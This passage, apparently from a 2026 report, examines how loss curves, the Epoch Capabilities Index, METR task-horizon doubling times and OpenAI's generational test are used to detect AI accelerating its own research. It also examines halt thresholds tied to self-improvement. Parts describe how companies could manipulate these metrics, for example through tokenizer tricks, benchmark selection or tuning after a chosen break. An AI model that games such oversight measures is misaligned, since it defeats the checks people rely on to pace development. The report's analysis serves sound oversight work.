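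A company could also manipulate the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a company had chosen an odd tokenizer or a new training objective to manipulate the number.

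### From loss to effective compute

A fall in loss isn't yet a rate of progress in effective compute. The conversion uses a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls as compute grows while the methods stay the same. A usual form is:

loss = *E* + *A* × (compute)^(−*α*)

*E* is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate *A* and the exponent *α* by training models of several sizes. Solving the formula for compute shows how much the old methods would have needed to reach a new loss:

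growth in effective compute = ((old loss − *E*) ÷ (new loss − *E*))^(1/*α*)

This example uses METR's two slopes and assumes a floor of 0.5 and a starting loss of 0.90 in both cases. In a slow year, the loss falls to 0.878, which reduces its distance to the floor from 0.40 to 0.378. In a fast year, it falls to 0.744, which reduces the distance to 0.244. The table shows what these reductions imply for two possible exponents.

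| Exponent *α* | Effective compute, slow year | Effective compute, fast year | Acceleration multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.1x | about 20,000x | 8.7 |
| 0.10 | 1.8x | about 140x | 8.7 |

The exponent strongly affects the amount of growth but not the multiplier, because it cancels when one logarithm is divided by the other. The floor does not cancel, so the multiplier would be 7.7 with a floor of zero and 9.6 with a floor of 0.6. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki names the unknown floor as one of the difficulties with the metric.

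The multiplier is above 7.1 in all of these cases. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute as the loss approaches its floor, so steady growth in effective compute should make the curve flatten, but OpenAI's curve steepened.

Outsiders can't tell from the record how much of this came from better methods, because OpenAI left out the compute used for each model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would let them begin to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better algorithms.

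### Why seven times faster in loss need not mean seven times faster in capability

OpenAI's slow period was unusually slow, so any return to a normal pace would look dramatic by comparison. Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

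A pseudonymous critic on the forum LessWrong thinks this may explain most of the increase. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used compute that it had not been able to use before. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would be long enough for this, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, which would make the steep slope a one-off, but considers it the default.

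The illustrative table shows how much the slow period matters. Anthropic's estimate for 2018–2024 is 4.2 × 2.8, or 11.8x a year, excluding post-training, which loss doesn't measure. With an exponent of 0.10, OpenAI's gain was only 1.8x in the slow year and 140x in the fast year. On a log scale, the fast pace was 8.7 times the slow pace but almost exactly twice the 2018–2024 pace. With an exponent of 0.05, it would be four times the 2018–2024 pace.

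Pretraining is also only one source of capability. Ivanov estimated how much the other sources contribute, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A simple formula predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained version. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the pace (with an interval of 35% to 75%) did not depend on better loss.

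Suppose the same split held at OpenAI before 2026, each fall in loss adds a fixed number of points, and gains from other sources continued at their old speed. Pretraining would then have supplied 48% of normal progress, and making it 7.1 times as fast would give an overall multiplier of 7.1 × 0.48 + 0.52, or about 3.9. But if Mowshowitz is right about the slow years, pretraining's share was much smaller. If it was a tenth, the multiplier would be 7.1 × 0.1 + 0.9, or about 1.6. Ivanov warns that the open-weight result may well not carry over to the leading companies' models, and the lower figure seems closer to OpenAI's situation.

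Equal reductions in loss may not bring equal gains in ability, and nobody has a formula for converting one into the other. OpenAI has reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. If abilities arrive in jumps like that, a sevenfold speedup in reducing loss could speed up some kinds of work more than sevenfold and others hardly at all.

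OpenAI's loss broke from its trend, but two benchmark indices, the Epoch index and METR's capability index, did not. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a model taking a benchmark can often write thousands of tokens before it answers. A model could therefore get much better at predicting tokens without improving equally on benchmarks.

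## Measuring progress with a combined benchmark index

Benchmark scores are more direct evidence of capability than loss is, but no single benchmark can show a long trend. New tests are often so hard that every model scores near zero, and Epoch AI finds that models tend to saturate a benchmark within one to three years. A capability index combines many benchmarks, so evaluators can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they share almost no useful tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Anthropic has built its own version, the AECI.

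### How the index works

The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the basic equation:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI score), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates models close to that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. More capable models score higher, but the gains shrink as scores near 100%.

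Epoch's example uses two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has an *α* of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has an *α* of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and values of *α* that together best reproduce all the known scores. It relies on tests having models in common. Suppose one model has been run only on old tests and another only on new ones. The scores of a third model run on both show how much harder the new tests are, which places the other two on one scale.

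Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) first built such an index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method did not use release dates or training compute, yet the best models' scores rose over time in roughly a straight line. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch has since changed the fitting method to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Each score now comes with a 90% interval.

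### What a point means

ECI scores have no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, because only the difference between them enters the equation. Doubling every capability and difficulty also changes nothing if every *α* is halved. Epoch chose a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, while Ho and colleagues used one on which GPT-5 scored 2.65. Because the zero is arbitrary, the ratio of 150 to 130 does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

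Dividing one growth rate by another is safer. If the best models used to gain 6 points a year and now gain 12, the ratio is 2. Relabelling the scale changes both rates by the same factor, so the ratio stays 2. Epoch AI's *FAQ* likewise states that a slope means nothing on its own, but a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress.

This still assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, which comes from the equation. Each ECI point multiplies a model's odds of success by a constant, about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. A rise from 50% to 73% therefore counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares this to IQ, where the spacing of scores also comes from the statistical model. Other curves can fit benchmark data just as well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers this fairly minor because the broad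 picture would look much the same. The bigger problem is that even a perfect scale of benchmark performance could be a distorted scale of capability.

The same progress can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the task horizon. At a steady 15 points a year, a one-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours after one year and 64 after two, a gain of 7 hours in the first year and 56 in the second. Treating twice the points per year as twice as fast is therefore a convention. It is useful because the index's nearly straight line gives a clear baseline rate, but a company that sets a 2x threshold has to state that it is using this convention.

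### The slope-ratio test

Ho and colleagues proposed a simple test for acceleration. They take the models that were the most capable when released, fit a line that can bend once, and divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it.

They tried this on simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled. When noise was moderate and all models sped up, the test detected the change within two to three months. But it also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations without any acceleration, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it as a prompt for further investigation, to be combined with other evidence.

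On real data, the test estimated that the rate of progress changed in April 2024. It rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the original scale, a ratio of 1.95, which is just below the preset threshold of 2 for an acceleration. Epoch links that speedup to the arrival of reasoning models, so a ratio close to 2 can evidently arise without AI doing the research.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

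Anthropic adopted the test in April 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The AECI draws on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. For the trend, Anthropic used only its own models at their best settings and left out any that did not beat their predecessors. It then broke the line at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the system card, transcribes the slopes from the legend of Anthropic's chart:

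| Trend broken at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The same scores can miss a 2x threshold, meet it exactly or pass it by a wide margin, depending on how the ratio is calculated. The highest ratio is the least reliable, because the line after Opus 4.6 is based on only two models, released about two months apart. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, that line's slope would have been about a third lower and the ratio about 2.9.

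In Epoch's public scores, the rate of progress is erratic over such short periods. Opus 4.6 came ten weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored 5 points higher, a rate of 25 points a year. Opus 4.7 added less than 1 point in the next ten weeks, a rate of 5 points a year. Each score is uncertain by about 2 points in either direction, which could account for much of the difference between the two rates.

Mythos Preview's score was especially uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. On a test with WeirdML's *α*, going from 50% to 52% corresponds to a gain of 1 ECI point, but going from 95% to 97% corresponds to 6.6. A few badly written questions could decide whether a model scores 95% or 97%, a difference that would count as five months of progress at 15 ECI points a year. Hard tests are still scarce. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,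 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Anthropic checked its result by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each past release using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It was still most uncertain about which benchmarks to include.

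Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they attributed them to human research without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were confidential. It added that the slope can only reflect any help earlier models gave in building Mythos Preview, whereas the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview will do for its successors.

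### Why Opus 4.7 fell back on the old trend

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The company's trend line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above that line, within the margin of error, while Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it.

This return to trend didn't affect the slope ratio because the test counts only record-setting models. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic reported in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier either. Such a test can therefore keep showing a speedup while the company's next releases follow the earlier trend.

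Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were released too close together for Opus 4.7 to show that Mythos Preview had not accelerated Anthropic's research, although some readers drew that conclusion. Even if staff had used Mythos Preview internally for some weeks, it would have had little time to influence Opus 4.7.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took it as a sign that Mythos Preview had been above trend because of its extra size. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also considered a larger training run among the most likely explanations, along with a fluke or Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. Todd doubted that AI help caused the jump, because earlier models had not made researchers productive enough to explain it.

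Model size explains the two results better than faster research does. Better research methods should have helped Opus 4.7 too, since Anthropic was developing it at around the same time. If so, the extra 5.8 points are a one-off gain equal to about five months of normal progress, and repeating it would take another unusual increase in size. But two models are too few to tell a single jump from a lasting increase in pace.

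### Anthropic's trend and the industry's

Todd noticed an apparent conflict between the two indices. Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but an outside estimate put its score on Epoch's at about 161, which was roughly on trend. Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics had more influence at the top of Epoch's.

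A commenter on the article pointed out that the outside estimate was only a conversion of Anthropic's own scores, so both charts used the same data for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chart compared the model with earlier Claude models, while the converted chart also included other companies' models.

Those comparisons can easily give different answers. Epoch's trend for the best models from any company was at about 159.6 in early April, so a score of 161 was unremarkable. Anthropic had been behind this frontier, with Opus 4.5 scoring 3 points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month. A company that is catching up will show a steep slope on its own chart even if the industry moves at its usual pace, and a threshold based on the company's own models would count this as acceleration.

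Todd had also heard that Anthropic calibrated its scale with the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving 130 to the October 2024 model instead of the weaker June one. This would make Anthropic's scores too high in comparisons with Epoch's, but it would not change the slope ratio, because stretching the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor.

### Epoch's search for an acceleration

The slope-ratio test assumes that progress follows straight lines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published nine days after the Mythos Preview system card, compared eight shapes for the trend. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five curved upwards, from a very gentle acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

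Epoch fitted all eight shapes to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML results. A flexible curve can always match past data closely, so Epoch judged the shapes by how well they predicted data not used in the fit. It fitted each shape to the early models, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. It also removed individual models, or blocks of data, to see whether a different shape would predict best.

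Frequent releases can also make progress look faster. One of Epoch's four ways of preparing the data corrects for this by spreading each gain evenly over the days between record-setting models. The main conclusions held under all four.

Three of the metrics (the ECI, the task horizon and the mathematics index) showed strong evidence of acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these metrics best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the upward curves predicted the metrics nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

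WeirdML showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted its data best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and companies have not focused on these conditions in reinforcement learning. However, the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three metrics that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much, which matters for a threshold on aggregate capabilities.

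In an update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated progress at 6 ECI points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, a ratio of about 2.2 between the unrounded slopes. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line started at 137.3, while the non-reasoning line was at 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace. A single line with a bend can't represent a jump, so a jump in the data makes the fitted slope steeper or moves the bend. This may be why Ho and colleagues found a bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

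The faster trend may now be steepening too. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch's September trend line predicts about 168 for early November, with a 90% prediction interval whose upper bound is about 174. One model at the edge of that interval is weak evidence of a new trend, but the rough doubling that METR found at Anthropic, with an interval of about 1.3x to 3x, also suggests acceleration (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

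### How the choice of tests affects the slope

The index also depends on which tests go into it. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though no model had answered any new questions. They also found that some Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* shows how a model's score changes when the index counts only one field, such as mathematics or software engineering.

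A company that measures itself mainly with coding tests will therefore see a steeper trend if its researchers concentrate on coding. Anthropic used the benchmarks its teams regularly track and acknowledged that this is also a selection. Most of these benchmarks are internal, which makes them hard for competitors to train for but also prevents outsiders from checking the selection.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, and Epoch acknowledges that it may overestimate some models as a result. If every generation gains the same few points from tuning, the level is too high but the slope is still right, whereas if developers start tuning harder after the chosen break, the slope ratio rises without a matching gain in ability. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch runs some tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards.

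Lewis's most serious objection is that benchmarks change along with the models they measure, because designers build tests that can distinguish current models. If new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, slowing progress could still look like a straight line. The statistical model can separate changes in the benchmarks from changes in the rate of progress, but only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Lewis doubts this assumption and suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and task horizons might be a shared artefact of measurement. If so, the agreement between the two metrics is weaker evidence than it appears.

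## Measuring progress by how fast task horizons double

The task horizon measures a model's ability in working time, which is easier to picture than points on an index. METR introduced the metric in March 2025 and has updated it since. The best models' horizons have doubled at fairly regular intervals, so the doubling time can be used to measure the pace of AI progress.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

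Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out a certain kind of file from a list of four, takes three seconds. A medium-length task, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes 56 minutes. One of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing financial trades, takes eight hours.

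Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average were timed on most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours.

A model then attempts each task several times, using tools for writing and running code, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The time the model takes doesn't count. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

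chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. Epoch uses a curve of the same shape for its index. It infers each test's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures difficulty by human working time.

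A model with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed at about half of two-hour tasks, but its odds vary from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Models perform reliably only on much shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

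### The series of doubling times

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons of the leading models between them lie close to a straight line, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time. Two doubling times give an acceleration multiplier:

acceleration multiplier = old doubling time ÷ new doubling time

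The multiplier is the old doubling time divided by the new one, because a shorter doubling time means faster progress. Ho and colleagues, for example, converted a change from seven months to four into a multiplier of 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75.

In METR's first estimates, Kwa and colleagues found that task horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. For 2024 models alone, the doubling time was 143 days. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the overall figure as seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024".

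In January, METR (2026) revised the series as Time Horizon 1.1. It expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table shows the doubling times before and after the revision. Its last row comes from Poleg's *The Task Horizon*, which reports the figures in METR's results file.

| Tasks and latest models included | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
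|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, early 2025 | 207 days | not given | 143 days |
| Original tasks, late 2025 | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, late 2025 | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1, April 2026 | 188 days | 129 days | not given |

The January revision alone gives doubling times of 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on the starting year, so a doubling time is of little use without its starting date.

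Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper, because the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. An evaluator who took the old doubling time from the original suite (165 days) and the current one from the new suite (131 days) would report a 1.26x acceleration even if the pace of progress had not changed.

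By spring 2026, a commonly quoted doubling time for task horizons was about 3.5 months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly.

A doubling time fitted over several years also reacts slowly to a recent change. If horizons double every four months for two years and then every two months for half a year, they double six times and then three times, for an average doubling time of 3.3 months over the 30 months. The pace has doubled, but the average shows it as only 1.2 times as fast. Fitting a separate line to the newest models avoids this delay, but that line depends on very few models.

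### Whether the trend broke in 2024

Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend at first, because only seven leading models fell within the period. However, o3 was further above the long-run trend line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). In August, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. By this estimate, most of the speedup came in 2025, and progress had become roughly 50% faster than the historical rate.

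A later reanalysis compared a straight line through METR's record-setting models with a line that could bend once. The bent line fitted better, even after a standard statistical penalty for its extra parameters. The analyst then refitted both lines thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, and the bent line still generally did better. Half of the estimated dates for the bend fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

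The date of the bend is uncertain because a small change in the data can move it a long way, especially if the slopes on either side are similar. The date matters for judging whether reasoning models caused the speedup. The first reasoning models came several months after the most likely dates, and some earlier models without built-in reasoning already seem to be on the faster trend. But a jump in ability when reasoning models arrived could have shifted the fitted bend, as it may have done in Epoch's index.

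Epoch AI fitted separate lines for reasoning models and other models, but cautioned that the split between them is not clean. Over the same few months, companies also used more reinforcement learning and let models use more compute while answering, and any of these changes could explain the speedup.

METR's way of measuring task difficulty could also have produced a false break. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and allowed a more flexible relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

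The flat stretch probably explains little of the bend in METR's chart. The best models crossed this range between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, so their horizons could have risen quickly without a matching gain in ability. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the rescaled results nearly matched METR's original horizons.

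The speedup on software tasks is probably real, since Epoch's index also shows one, but its date and size are uncertain. Lewis's concern that both metrics share a flaw is also unresolved.

### Using the doubling time in a threshold

METR is independent of the AI companies and publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can check its trend, which they cannot do with Anthropic's internal index. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, used this data to test METR's assumption that it knows exactly how long each task takes a human. Allowing for errors in those times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less reliable, because a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

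If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles, but the time between doublings stays the same. A threshold based on how fast horizons double is therefore less affected by this kind of error than one based on the horizon itself, provided that the estimates for short and long tasks are off by a similar factor. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would look too short, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they really do. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

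The estimates are weakest for the newest models, which matter most for calculating the current rate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings, or about nine and a half months of progress if horizons double every 3.5 months. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

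METR had too few long tasks to do better, and people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or more. METR used estimates for the other 26. Getting two people to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

An evaluator can partly avoid this problem by using the 80% horizon, which is shorter. Kwa and colleagues found that it doubled every 204 days, almost the same rate as the 50% horizon. Todd used Anthropic's index to predict that Mythos Preview would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, which is longer than any task in METR's suite. He predicted an 80% horizon of only about six hours.

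METR's November update added much longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had warned that difficulty might scale differently with human time on such tasks, so going from 16 to 32 hours could take more or less improvement than going from one hour to two. The update also added more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. AI research requires the kind of judgment used in designing evaluations, so a trend on tasks that a program can score may overstate how fast models are improving at research.

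The doubling time also varies between kinds of work. Kwa and colleagues got about 70 days on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 on their own tasks, possibly because the benchmark's time estimates were too low for easy problems. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. A company could therefore measure a speedup on METR's tasks when its own research had sped up much less.

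METR's coverage also has gaps. As of May, it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and it publishes estimates only for public models. A company's research may speed up because of an internal model missing from the chart.

### Faster growth without help from AI

Even a perfectly measured fall in the doubling time would not show that AI had accelerated research, because the doubling time might have fallen anyway. Todd reports a common argument that horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for a task of several weeks may need few new skills for one of several months.

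Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task. Its chance of finishing falls to 50% after about 69 steps, which is its 50% horizon. If it learns to catch nine out of ten of those mistakes, the failure rate falls to 0.1% per step and the horizon rises to about 693 steps. That one improvement increases the horizon tenfold, or by more than three doublings, even if researchers are working no faster than before.

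A commenter on Todd's article objected that people do not develop this way, because a junior developer who can handle tasks lasting several weeks is still much worse than a senior one at planning and guiding a large project over months or years. Longer tasks may therefore keep requiring new skills. The data are inconclusive. In 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted far better than a curve rising to infinity on a finite date, but by April 2026 Epoch found that several accelerating curves also predicted horizons well.

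Kwa and colleagues note that a future artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that horizons are probably the wrong metric for studying explosive growth, because they can go to infinity while other measures of intelligence do not. If horizons went to infinity, their doubling time would shrink towards zero and the multiplier would pass any threshold, including 2x and 5x, however fast the underlying research was progressing.

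### Halting at a two-month horizon

The May 2026 critique of OpenAI's 5x threshold instead proposes halting development when an independent body judges that a model's 50% horizon has reached two months. The critique bases this limit on roughly how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. It acknowledges that the number is somewhat arbitrary and may even be too permissive, but puts more weight on committing to a concrete limit in advance.

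A limit on how capable a model may become holds regardless of how fast the model got there. An evaluator can apply it without a baseline rate, proof that AI caused the progress, or months of waiting to see whether a speedup lasts. It also covers a model that becomes dangerous through steady progress, which a speed threshold could miss.

The disadvantage is that a fixed level gives no warning of acceleration below it. AI could speed up research considerably by doing many tasks of a few days each, and the rule would still allow development to continue. Faster progress would also leave less time to prepare before the limit is reached. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, the last two doublings before the halt take seven months, and at five times that speed they take about six weeks.

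The rule also depends on the length of the horizon, which METR can measure less reliably than how fast the horizon grows. An error by a factor of 2.3 hardly affects the doubling time, but it would move the date of the halt by about four months. The policy would also have to specify whose working time defines the two-month limit. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The gap would probably narrow on longer projects, as contractors learned the code, but it could still determine whether a model had reached the limit.

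METR counts a month of work as about 167 hours, so a two-month horizon is about 334 hours, more than 20 times the level at which METR considered its measurements unreliable in May. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of that length would take 33,400 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work. METR could estimate the times instead, but a company facing a halt would have good reason to dispute the estimates.

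According to the critique, the limit was hopefully about two years away at a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Measured in working hours, it appears to be closer. Going from 16 hours to 334 takes 4.4 doublings, or about 15 months from the release of Mythos Preview, so the halt would come in the summer of 2027. Starting from the ends of Mythos Preview's interval instead of 16 hours gives a range of 9 to 19 months.

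## Measuring progress in model generations

OpenAI's threshold compares how long a model generation takes now with how long one took in 2024. It does not use an index, a doubling time or a loss curve.

### The text of the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps the company as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development. The company has promised to halt at that level.

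A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two indicators. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The "lagging indicator" is that the model causes "a generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Wall-clock time is calendar time, regardless of how many people or chips were at work. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is "just 4 weeks", which implies that equivalent progress took about 20 weeks in 2024.

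This wording still applied in early December 2026. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment and better reflect the abilities of future models. The announcement did not mention the speed test.

OpenAI's recent assessments of self-improvement rely on tasks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes five evaluations, including speeding up the training of a small language model and finding 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78% on the bug evaluation, below OpenAI's provisional threshold for High. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High in November, the first publicly released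 model to do so. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section on evaluations for High self-improvement but none on evaluations for Critical self-improvement, although it has one for Critical biological capabilities.

Such tasks can show whether a model is becoming a research scientist, but not how long a generation takes. The same is true of the figures on OpenAI's research in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday, and it was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

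### Why count in generations

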